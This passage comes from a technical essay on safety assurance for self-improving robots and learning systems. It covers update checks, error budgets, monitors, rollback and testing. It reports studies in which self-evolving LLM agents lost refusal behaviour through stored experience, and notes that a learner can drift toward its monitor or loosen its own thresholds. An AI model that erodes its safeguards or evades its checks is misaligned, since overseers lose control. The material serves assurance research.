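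Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and the separation $\Delta$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations.

With a million updates, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each update gets an error rate of one in a million. This puts the cut-off 4.75 standard deviations from the centre of the unsafe updates and 3.75 from the centre of the safe ones. About 0.0087% of safe updates lie beyond the cut-off, so the check accepts about 87 in every million safe updates. A budget of 1 is also far too high for a robot, since it allows the check to accept one unsafe update on average if every proposal is unsafe.

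Dividing a risk budget of 0.01 evenly over 50 updates gives each update a limit of 0.02%, as in the opening example. At a separation of 1, the check accepts 0.55% of safe updates, or about 0.3 in a lifetime. At a separation of 3, it accepts 29%, or about 15.

### How more testing raises the ceiling

The separation isn't a fixed property of the robot. If the check averages the results of independent simulated runs, then four times as many runs halve the spread of the average and so double the separation. For 50 updates and a budget of 0.01, the ceiling changes like this:

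| Separation | Runs needed, relative to a separation of 1 | Safe updates accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 46.4 |

The same applies over a longer lifetime. With a million updates and a total risk budget of 1%, the failure-free test from the opening example needs about 184,000 runs per update instead of 85,000, and an update that fails once in a million deliveries passes 83% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because even Scrivens's extension of it to changing conditions assumes an upper limit on how different the safe and unsafe distributions can become, and a developer who keeps adding tests removes that limit.

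The check takes computing time and rejects some updates that meet the requirement. An update that fails once in 20,000 deliveries meets the one-in-10,000 requirement, but almost never completes 184,000 runs without a failure. The error budget also covers only chance in the sampling, not flaws in the simulator, such as a lack of red paint.

The companion experiments show that a check reveals little about an update unless it runs the updated controller. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 for three simulated robots. On a controller with 240 weights, all 18 classifiers failed the two conditions, including a neural network that had labelled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. But when Scrivens gave three other checks full access to the simulation that defined the right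 answer, two of them accepted no unsafe updates. The results are therefore strong evidence against judging updates from their weights alone, but only weak evidence against thorough testing.

### What a sound verifier gains and pays

A sound verifier accepts only updates that it has proved safe, so its false-acceptance rate is zero and it never uses up the budget. Scrivens uses a simple one that, like the certified boxes for update checks, approves a region of weights in advance. It starts from a controller that keeps a distance of at least $m$ from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the weights. Any controller whose weights lie within

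$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

of the original then shifts the path by less than $m$, so it can't hit anything in those scenarios.

This ball is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the weights. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe controllers, so safe and unsafe updates don't overlap there. To fall outside the theorem, a check needs information that separates some safe updates from all unsafe ones, whether or not it is called a verifier.

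The ball is usually tiny. For the 240-weight controller, Scrivens found a margin of 0.326 and estimated $L$ at 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed updates without an error, but these updates typically changed each weight by only 0.00033. The classifiers were tested on changes of about 0.01, and fewer than one update in a million of that size falls inside the ball. With provable constants, increasing the network from 84 to 17,408 weights raised $L$ from 54 to 6,533 and shrank the radius from 0.009 to 0.00003.

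A system can move further by verifying the controller again near the edge of a ball and drawing a new ball there. Ten balls in a row improved the 240-weight controller's score by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens shows in detail, the learner gained performance by reducing its safety margin from 0.357 to 0.050. For a simulated arm moving among obstacles, one of five training runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. A valid bound would have prevented these, but Scrivens estimated $L$ from samples in that experiment.

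The test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a similar weakness. Scrivens allowed 147,456 added weights to change and called the model safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes inside the ball were safe, but 92 of 100 changes outside it were also safe. The constant was an estimate, and Scrivens had capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the starting weights. For a network like GPT-2, the provable radius is about 0.00018, enough for about 3.5 training steps.

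In a later test on a language model with 7.6 billion weights, the ball check approved 151 of 200 training steps, but the final model still failed a stricter safety test of 50 prompts. Either the estimated constants were too small or the model had no safety margin to begin with.

### No check is right about every program

More testing and better proofs can't produce a perfect check for arbitrary software. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no checking program can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A computer has checked the proof.

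Let $p$ be the current program, which outputs 0 and so scores 0. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect check $V$, and consider a candidate $q$ that works as follows:

1. It runs $V$ on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$.
2. If $V$ accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If $V$ rejects, it outputs 1.

If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1, so $V$ has blocked a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

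The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Whether a program is better than a fixed $p$ is such a question. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the check, and they extend the proof to a search that only has to find one improvement among the proposals. Random decisions don't help if the check must be right at least two thirds of the time, because a program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Keeping the check secret makes $q$ harder to find, but $q$ still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a check that consults a person.

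Either half of the requirement is easy to meet on its own. For example, a check that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. A more useful check accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement. It also makes no false acceptances, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

Limits on computation restore the full guarantee. If the score counts only what a program does within $T$ steps, and there are finitely many candidates, the check can simulate them all. The trick with $q$ then fails because the check takes more than $T$ steps, so a candidate that runs it will time out. The parcel robot's detector already has such a limit, since it is a fixed network that performs the same number of calculations on every image and can't run the update check inside itself.

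That makes a perfect check possible in principle, though often not in practice. For a robot that interacts with its surroundings, the simulation has to cover every sequence of observations. Ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give up to $10^{20}$ sequences, and a camera can produce far more than ten images. Robot developers are therefore limited by computing time, and self-reference hardly matters unless the robot can also write its own code.

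### Keeping the family of models bounded

A different limit applies to systems that enlarge their own models. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if all the models it could ever reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. If capacity is unbounded, no amount of data is enough for every possible distribution of examples.

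For instance, a learner might fit curves and add one more bend whenever that improves its score. Each step looks justified, yet the learner can eventually fit any pattern, including noise. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that accepts a change only if the new model stays within a fixed family and its error on separate validation data falls by a set margin beyond the statistical uncertainty. That margin also limits the number of updates. If the error starts at 10%, the best model in the family has an error of 4%, and each update must reduce the error by at least one percentage point, the learner can accept at most six updates.

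A robot whose network stays the same size automatically meets the capacity condition, but the resulting guarantee is weak. Ignoring constants, the uncertainty is about $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the capacity and $n$ is the number of validation examples. With a capacity of a million, reducing the uncertainty to one percentage point would take ten billion images. The theorem also assumes that the data always come from the same distribution, which is no longer true once the city paints its pavements.

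### Drift that every check allows

Even a perfect check of a measured score can let the true quality fall. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which this happens without deception or self-reference. Applied to the parcel robot, their example is a test of ten deliveries with a limit of ten minutes each. The original version completes all ten correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update raises the score by making one delivery fast enough to count, but also ruins another that was slow but correct. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of correct deliveries has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

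Small permitted losses can also add up. A check may allow a slight decline because declines that small are hard to measure reliably, or because the update brings other benefits. If it allows a loss of 0.1 percentage points each time, 50 updates can take a success rate from 99% to 94%. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without error control. The parcel robot's developer can prevent most of it by comparing each candidate with the originally approved version as well as the current one, so that the tolerance applies once to the whole sequence.

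### Measured erosion in software agents

The best evidence on long sequences of changes comes from software agents, language models that carry out tasks and learn from the results. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store summaries of past tasks and consult the most relevant ones later. The models' weights never changed, and the stored experience came only from harmless tasks. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions in a simulated household. The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions that succeeded, including in a control where the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length.

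| Model | Before | With extra text | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 22.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

All five models became less safe with experience, and the control suggests the content of the memories was responsible. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks, and the agents became more likely to act when they should have refused. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

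*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop. A coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming work. In models that retrained their own weights, the researchers measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline.

*SEABench* (2026) argues that a before-and-after comparison of this kind doesn't trace particular failures to the agent's own changes. Zhao and colleagues' control answers part of that objection. Decline also isn't universal. *SAHOO* (2026), which adds safeguards to repeated self-improvement, measured how far a system moved from its original goals on 189 tasks. Drift was flat or falling on 121 of them and rising on 68.

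These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and refusing a harmful request is very different from finding a pavement edge, so the results don't provide a failure rate for a robot. But they do show that useful, harmless experience can weaken safe behaviour that nobody is testing, including through an agent's memory. An update check limited to new weights would have missed the changes in Zhao and colleagues' agents.

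### Error budgets in practice

Many self-improving agents keep any change that scores higher on a fixed set of tests. In *PACE* (2026), this greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a repeat without random variation showed that 72% to 100% of them were not real improvements. The statistical checks accepted fewer than one change per run. The agents themselves may be no more careful than the greedy rule. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models committed to changes based on a single test conversation.

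Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, spread an error budget over a sequence whose length nobody knows in advance. Attempt $k$ may use an error rate of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these rates add up to $\delta$ over an endless sequence. If each test is valid for its candidate, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most $\delta$. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the thousandth gets 0.000005%. One of their tests has a 90% chance of confirming a real improvement of five percentage points with about 9,500 paired comparisons on the first attempt and 25,200 on the thousandth. Rejected and interrupted attempts use up budget too, so restarting the software must not reset the count.

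Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted. Their method, TRUST, can relax its standard as accepted changes accumulate, so it blocks fewer good ones. On three benchmarks with two language models, it cut the average share of harmful acceptances from 45.59% under the greedy rule to 2.78% and reached the highest average final score. Such checks don't guarantee better final scores, however. *TAME* (2026) cites work by Hu and Tang in which statistical checks did no better than greedy acceptance by the end of a run.

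A limit on the share of accepted updates that are harmful suits qualities such as delivery time, where a later update can repair a mistake. It is too weak for staying on the pavement, because a 5% limit permits five harmful updates among 100 accepted ones. For that requirement, the developer needs to limit the chance of accepting even one unsafe update, and to test safety directly. An average score can rise while the robot permanently loses the ability to handle one kind of kerb. *SAGE* (2026) therefore compares the old and new versions test by test, and counts losses more heavily than gains.

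The guarantees also need valid test data. If the learner has already received feedback from the same tests, its candidates may suit those tests better than conditions on the street. Gao and colleagues correct for this, but the developer has to assume a maximum size for the effect. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines published tests in one improvement loop and states that nobody has proved the combination safe, partly because each accepted change alters the conditions for judging the next. The learner must also be unable to edit the check. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a guarantee for one improvement mechanism must be rechecked whenever that mechanism changes.

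Changing conditions are the hardest problem for a robot because they are usually why it needs to learn. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that ordinary error budgets hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and that the available bounds for changing data are too wide to be useful over realistic periods. The developer therefore needs new tests for the painted streets, and these use up part of what remains of the 1%. Once none is left, the robot keeps its current version until the developer can justify a new budget.

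## Coordinating the learner, the monitors, the update check and the fallback

An error budget protects the robot only if a component other than the learner tracks the budget and can stop the learner when it runs out. Designers also have to decide in advance which component takes priority when they conflict, for example when the monitor raises an alarm while the update check is still running, or when the fallback overrides the first action of an update that the check accepted.

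### Two chances to refuse a plan

RoboSAPIENS, the European project behind MAPLE-K, gives two separate parts the power to refuse a change. Larsen, Ali and colleagues, in *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, describe the intended sequence:

1. The Legitimate step tests the plan in a digital twin, and sometimes through experiments on the robot itself.
2. A plan that passes goes to the trustworthiness checker, a set of monitors connected directly to the robot's control software. The checker tests whether the assumptions behind the plan hold at that moment. It also has to establish that the loop really did the verification, for example by requiring a certificate.
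3. If the checker agrees, the robot adopts the plan. After a refusal, the loop can plan again, and engineers can update the managing system by hand if it finds nothing acceptable.

The second check is useful because the Legitimate step can correctly verify a plan for a situation that the robot is not in. The checker also covers experiments that the loop requests in order to learn. One of the project's test cases is a research ship that its owners lengthened by 5 m, which made the old model of its motion inaccurate. To collect data for a new model, the ship has to sail in a zigzag, which is safe only with enough clear water around it.

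Larsen and colleagues put the word "guarantee" in quotation marks because the whole loop depends on sensor data that could be wrong. If both checks rely on the same faulty sensor, having two helps very little.

Much of the software that connects these parts now exists. According to the feature list of robosapiensIO, the project's software platform, the orchestration of the loop, the messaging and the shared knowledge store are done. The project has run them on a TurtleBot 4, a small research robot, and in its simulator. A first version of the trustworthiness checker has also run on the TurtleBot. Two features on the list are unfinished, saving a type of learned model in the knowledge store and reading and writing historical data there. Both would help with rolling back an update.

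The checks are less developed. In robosapiensIO's *Hello world* example, something blocks part of a simulated TurtleBot's laser scanner, and the loop changes how the robot rotates to compensate. The Legitimate step in this example checks only that the plan was ready in time. Developers can replace it with a real safety check, but an assessor can't assume from the name "Legitimate" that the step verifies safety. The tutorial for robosapiensIO's *Trustworthiness Checker* describes a working program that compares streams of data with a written specification. It can read data from ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, but can't yet send results back to it.

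Most of the loop for the industrial robots was still a plan in 2025. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) said the project was in an early phase and still implementing MAPLE-K. A month later, according to *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), the project had not yet equipped its mobile robot with the loop.

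Newer work supports the checks but doesn't show the whole loop in operation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) includes a formal model of a robot that unscrews laptop screens, with an adaptation controller made of six state machines. *UAMTERS* (2026) measures the quality of the test suites that the Legitimate step needs by planting faults and counting how many the tests detect. In *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, 16 practitioners from the four industrial cases tried a tool for listing uncertainties at the design stage.

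The RoboSAPIENS project aims for demonstration up to technology readiness level 4 (validation in a laboratory), according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official EU report on the project to June 2025. The project's work plan schedules validation on four lab-scale cases between September 2025 and December 2026. The project has results for parts of the loop, such as the ODiSAR detector, but the platform's documentation gives no figures for how often the two checks stop a bad plan or block a good one.

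### From choosing a setting to rewriting the rules

Other designs differ mainly in how much the managing system may change. The metacontroller has the least freedom. *Model-based Self-awareness Patterns for Autonomy* (Hernández Corbato, 2013) proposed it as a controller for the robot's own control system. One loop manages software components, and a second loop above it manages the functions those components perform, such as navigation. A mobile robot with a metacontroller recovered from failures in its control system by reconfiguring itself.

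*MROS* (Rezende Silva, Bozhinoski and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to robots that use ROS. Engineers write a model that lists each function, the alternative designs that can perform it, and the safety and energy use they expect from each design. During operation, observers measure the actual values. A logical reasoner then compares them with the requirements and selects another design if necessary.

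In the case study, a wheeled robot crossed a factory floor with unexpected obstacles, using 27 designs that differed in settings such as maximum speed and acceleration. Adaptation reduced the share of time the robot spent violating the safety requirement from 2.5% to 0.96%, and the energy requirement from 2.98% to 1.86%. The share of successful missions rose from 65.2% to 78.5%.

The explicit model helps an assessor, who can read all 27 designs. But MROS has no separate part that can block the reasoner's choice, and the expected values may be wrong on a new floor. MROS also changes designs by shutting down the navigation program and starting a new one, so something else has to keep the robot safe in between.

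A later framework, *ROSA* (2025), has no explicit coordination. Its monitoring, analysis, planning and execution steps communicate only through a shared knowledge base, which makes each one easy to replace. A developer who added a safety check would have to prevent the execution step from reading a plan before the check had stored its approval.

Retraining gives the managing system more freedom. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, designed an architecture for the US Navy, which wants to track activity on ships' decks by camera. It combines several image classifiers, each with two sets of weights. One set keeps learning, while the other stays in reserve and changes only under three conditions:

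- A person has approved the change, unless the developer has switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The reserve weights fail those standards, or the new ones perform better and the developer has allowed replacements for that reason.

A runtime monitor can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down, so a minor problem doesn't have to end in a shutdown. The design also includes a predictor, which generates data the system is likely to encounter later, and a certifier, which uses those data to estimate when the system will fail.

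Goodman and colleagues tested part of this on images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees identified all the digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120. Retraining extended the useful range considerably when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The stated rates overlap (10 degrees per step in the fast test, 5 to 20 in the slow one), so the results don't show how fast the rotation can change before retraining stops helping. The researchers left the predictor and certifier for later work, so the recertification part of the design has no experimental support.

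*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, because it also changes the rules by which it adapts. It uses three loops. A fast controller applies fixed rules in an emergency. In calmer periods, a language model plans changes using past records and a predictive model. A second language model, the meta-learner, periodically reviews the results and rewrites the planner's instructions and thresholds. In one example, it lowers the threshold for dangerous server use from 90% to 80%, so that the planner adds a server before the emergency rule is triggered.

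The main test used SWIM, a simulated website that can add servers or leave out optional content. With GPT-5 as the planner, POLARIS reached a total utility of 5,445, slightly above the two best earlier methods, which reached 5,378 and 5,306. However, 6.2% of its responses were late, compared with 3.3% and 0.6% for those methods. If late responses were the safety requirement, POLARIS would be the worst of the three. Removing the meta-learner from a version with a smaller language model lowered the utility from 5,294 to 3,904 and raised late responses from 6% to 18%.

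| Design | What it may change | What can refuse a change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE-K | Plans, settings and learned models | Legitimate step and trustworthiness checker | Parts of the loop run on a small robot and in simulation |
| MROS | The choice among prepared designs | No separate part | Fewer violations and more successful missions |
| Goodman and colleagues | Weights and training data | Performance standards and, optionally, a person | Retraining helped with slow change only |
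| POLARIS | Plans, instructions and thresholds | A verifier, which checks plans | High utility, but more late responses than the best alternatives |

### Authority, timing and rollback

A sensible rule is that any safety component may make the system more cautious by itself, but new behaviour must pass all of them. The monitor can then trigger the fallback without waiting for the update check, the update check can't switch the fallback off, and the learner can only propose updates. However, each component that can reject updates will also block some good ones. If three components each wrongly reject 10% of good updates, and their errors are independent, only about 73% get through.

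The loops should also run at clearly different speeds. *A MAPE-K-Based Method for Architectural Conformance Checking in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024) describes a robot that keeps a set distance from a wall. One loop adjusts its wheels, and a higher loop tunes the parameters of the first. The higher loop must wait for the wheels to respond to a new parameter before it can evaluate the change. A slow loop can't handle emergencies, however. POLARIS averages 7.6 seconds per reasoning cycle, so it has a separate fast controller.

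The system needs a default behavior while a check is pending. In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024), the robot holds each command until a digital twin approves it, and takes new sensor readings if the command isn't approved. This suits a robot that can safely wait for an answer. An update to the weights can wait longer, because the old version or the fallback stays in control. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the system should treat the update as rejected.

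An approval should also expire, because an update that was safe an hour ago may not suit the conditions now. Each approval should record the version tested, the conditions it covers and the time of the test. Messages in robosapiensIO now carry time stamps and unique identifiers, which a developer could use to match each approval to its proposal.

Learning should stop when the sensor data are suspect, when the error budget is used up, or after several rejections in a row, since more attempts mainly give a bad update more chances to pass. It should also stop when performance no longer improves, because further changes add risk with little benefit.

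People are too slow for the fast loops but well suited to decisions that can wait. The system should call a person when no candidate update passes the check, when an assumption in the safety case proves false, and after every rollback.

To make a rollback possible, the developer has to save the old weights together with the monitor's thresholds, the normal data used to set them and any stored experience, all as one version. Restoring only some of these creates a combination that nobody has tested. The monitors also have to keep running during the change. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) found that changing a monitor in place took about 1 millisecond, compared with 5 for reinstalling it. More importantly, the modified monitor kept its intermediate results. Without them, a heater's monitor that had already counted 1.5 seconds above 90 °C would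 restart its count at zero.

### One event in the water heater

The following event involves the Type III water heater, in which a network computes new settings. All the numbers are illustrative. The target temperature is 80 °C, and the same limit of 90 °C for 2 seconds applies. The heater holds two litres of well-mixed water, and the calculation leaves out sensor delays and heat stored in the heating element.

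A setting consists of a base power $B$, in kilowatts, and a correction $K$, the number of kilowatts the controller removes for each degree above 80. If $q$ is the flow in litres per second and $T_{\text{in}}$ the inlet temperature, the outflow settles at

$$T=80+\frac{B-4.2\,q\,(80-T_{\text{in}})}{4.2\,q+K}.$$

The approved setting has $B=27.3$ and $K=1.3$. Its proof covers inlet temperatures up to 20 °C and flows from 3 to 6 litres per minute.

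The event begins when somebody connects a solar preheater, which raises the inlet temperature from 15 to 30 °C. At full flow, the outflow would rise only to 83.7 °C, so a monitor that checked only the outflow temperature would give no warning. But if somebody also half-closed the tap, the outflow would pass 90 °C after about 13 seconds and settle at 91.1 °C.

After 2 seconds, the monitor has two inlet readings above 20 °C and raises an alarm. The fallback takes over with a fixed power of 8.4 kW, and a mechanical switch cuts the power if the flow drops below 2.1 litres per minute. With the inlet at 30 °C, this keeps the outflow at or below 87.1 °C. At full flow, the outflow is only 50 °C, so users get lukewarm water.

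The network trains in the digital twin and proposes its first update after 20 minutes. It has used only full-flow data, for which a weak correction gives the steadiest power, so it proposes $B=21$ and $K=0.5$. The update check tests the extremes of flow and inlet temperature. Testing the extremes is enough here because the outflow always gets hotter as the flow falls or the inlet warms.

| Setting | Full flow, cold inlet | Full flow, warm inlet | Half flow, cold inlet | Half flow, warm inlet |
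|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80.0 °C | 83.7 °C | 89.0 °C | 91.1 °C |
| First update | 73.2 °C | 80.0 °C | 90.4 °C | 94.8 °C |
| Second update | 76.3 °C | 80.0 °C | 84.9 °C | 87.0 °C |

The first update works perfectly in the conditions that prompted it, but the check rejects it because it overheats the water at half flow, even with a cold inlet, where the approved setting was safe. The fallback stays in control while the network trains again, this time with half-flow data. The network's second update, $B=21$ and $K=1.3$, passes after 34 minutes. A last check confirms that the current flow and inlet temperature are within the tested range, and the heater starts using the new setting.

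The developer also tracks a safety performance indicator, a quantity that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In this example it is the highest outflow temperature of the day. The update check predicted at most 87.0 °C, and the developer set the limit at 88 °C. On the ninth day the indicator reaches 88.6 °C. Nobody has been in danger, but the prediction was wrong, so the managing system withdraws the update, stops the learner and calls an engineer.

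The heater first returns to the fallback rather than the approved setting, which could overheat the water while the inlet is still warm. The engineer finds that the flow meter reads 3 litres per minute when the true flow is 2.4, which explains the 88.6 °C exactly. At the true flow, the approved setting would heat the water to 91.2 °C even with a cold inlet, so the engineer replaces the meter and disconnects the preheater before restoring that setting.

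In this case the older version was more dangerous, because the second update would have stayed below 90 °C despite the faulty meter. The rollback was still right, because nobody knew this when the indicator crossed its limit. It worked because the managing system checked the conditions for the old version instead of assuming an approved version is always safe.

### Failures that come from the combination

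The system can fail even when each part works as designed. Control loops can keep reacting to each other's changes if one of them acts before it can measure the effect of the last change. A new server in SWIM takes 60 seconds to start, long enough for POLARIS to complete nearly eight reasoning cycles. Unless the planner accounts for the server still starting, it may request another in the next cycle, then remove both when the load falls. Pandey and colleagues instruct their planner to respect waiting periods. In their second test, where the system switches between image-recognition models, POLARIS made 112 switches, compared with 865 for the earlier method.

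The water heater could fall into a similar cycle. If the rule for leaving the fallback depended only on the outflow temperature, a harmless 50 °C would restore the old setting, and two seconds later the inlet alarm would trigger the fallback again. The rule also has to depend on the reason for the alarm. A minimum time in each mode limits the damage if the rule is wrong.

RoboSAPIENS plans two loops for its factory robots, one that assigns routes to the whole fleet and one in each robot that steers around people. If several robots slow down for a group of workers, the fleet loop could treat the delay as a blocked aisle and send every robot to the next aisle, where the same thing happens. To prevent this, each robot should report why it slowed down, and the fleet loop should wait for the robots to settle before it reassigns routes.

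A learner can also adapt to the monitor without intending to deceive it. In Goodman and colleagues' architecture, images the system labels confidently can enter the classifiers' training data, and some of its trust scores measure how close a new image is to that data. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the system may confidently label it as a 9 and store it. The next upside-down 6 then closely matches an image with the same wrong label, so its trust score rises. The architecture's separate test set can reveal forgetting, but not this error unless it contains upside-down digits. Developers should therefore calculate at least one trust score from data the learner can't alter.

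A sound check can still be too slow. If clouds changed the heater's inlet temperature every 20 minutes, an update designed for one temperature would arrive 14 minutes after the temperature had changed. The second update avoids this because its check covered the whole range from 15 to 30 °C. Slow checks can also create a queue. If the learner proposes an update every 3 minutes and each check takes 4, after a day 120 proposals are waiting and the newest will wait 8 hours. The simplest solution is to keep only the latest proposal.

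The combination is hardest to assure when the highest level learns too. The POLARIS verifier checks plans against limits such as a maximum of three servers. Pandey and colleagues describe no similar check on the meta-learner's own changes, which can alter the thresholds that trigger the emergency rules. Lowering a danger threshold from 90% to 80% is cautious, but the same mechanism could raise it to 95%. Pandey and colleagues list how to assure language-based reasoning as an open question.

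### Does a fixed top level end the regress?

A learning system that supervises another learning system needs assurance too, and so would a third learner added to supervise the second. The obvious solution is to keep the highest level of supervision fixed, so that engineers can verify it once.

The top level only has to prevent dangerous outcomes, which is often much simpler than finding good updates. The heater's fallback and flow switch keep the water below 90 °C whatever the network proposes, provided that they have priority and the inlet stays at or below 30 °C. However, the fixed limits must apply to the hazard itself, unlike the bounds in Rao and Advani's experiment, which applied to training settings.

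The main objection to a fixed level is that its assumptions are fixed too. Suppose a second preheater raises the inlet temperature to 45 °C. At half flow, the fallback would still be safe, with an outflow of 85 °C. At a flow just above the flow switch's limit, the calculated outflow would be 102 °C, so in practice the water would boil. The fallback, which has the most authority, would then be causing the hazard, and nothing else in the heater could correct it.

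Someone outside the system therefore has to revise the top level when its assumptions fail, and RoboSAPIENS allows for this with manual updates. The regress ends with an organisation's engineers, who can also make mistakes. But they can spend weeks on a change and test it before release, which a managing system usually can't do while the robot is moving.

Some designers may want a compromise in which the learning level can tighten safety limits but only a person can relax them. The POLARIS meta-learner could then lower its danger threshold to 80% but not raise it again. Over time, such a system may become too cautious to be useful. It also isn't always obvious which direction is more cautious. Braking earlier makes a parcel robot safer on a pavement but not on a railway crossing. The developer would have to prove for each limit that tightening it is safe in every condition.

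A fixed top level works well for hazards that sensors can measure and a simple fallback can prevent. It works less well for a drone with a damaged motor, because the fallback may itself have to learn how the drone now flies. In that case, engineers can set in advance how the fallback learns, but not what it learns.

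## Testing a system that keeps changing

If engineers can't fix in advance what a component learns, they have to rely more on tests, even though each update can make the results outdated.

### How many missions a claim needs

Suppose each of the parcel robot's deliveries fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of completing $n$ deliveries without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a thousand, the developer needs enough failure-free deliveries that a robot with $p=0.001$ would have at most a 5% chance of matching them:

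$$(1-0.001)^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.999}\approx2{,}995.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln0.05$ is close to $-3$, so $\ln0.05/\ln(1-p)$ is about $3/p$, the rule already applied to simulated runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free deliveries | Time for one robot at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
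| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |

A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 deliveries for the middle row.

A fleet of 100 robots could finish 3,000 deliveries in a day and a half, provided they all run the same version. If each robot learns separately, each controller has only 30 failure-free deliveries, which show that it fails less than 9.5% of the time.

An update resets the count for the same reason. Test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). If the robot completes 3,000 clean deliveries and then installs an update that fails once in 100 deliveries, it has a 37% chance of completing the next 100 without a failure. A developer who kept counting would then report 3,100 clean deliveries and a failure rate below one in a thousand, when the true rate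 was ten times higher. A robot that updates every week makes only 140 deliveries with each version, which can show at best that the failure rate is below 2.1%.

### When earlier missions still count

Developers can save some of this testing if they can justify extra assumptions. One method is conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from partial prior knowledge and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the developer's design analysis justifies 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The worst case for the claim "below one in 1,000" puts that 80% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After $n$ clean deliveries, confidence in the claim is

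$$\frac{0.8\,(1-10^{-4})^n}{0.8\,(1-10^{-4})^n+0.2\,(1-10^{-3})^n},$$

which reaches 95% after about 1,730 deliveries instead of 2,995. This is now a degree of belief, and it is only as good as the initial 80%. If the analysis behind that figure examined the old weights, an update removes the head start along with the delivery count.

A developer may also have reason to think that a change has made things no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through the case of a driverless car that has driven safely through winter and now faces summer. In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On that basis, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving brings diminishing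 returns, since it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. (Anyone using the method should recompute the figures. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844, but the printed constraints allow a case in which it is 0.827.)

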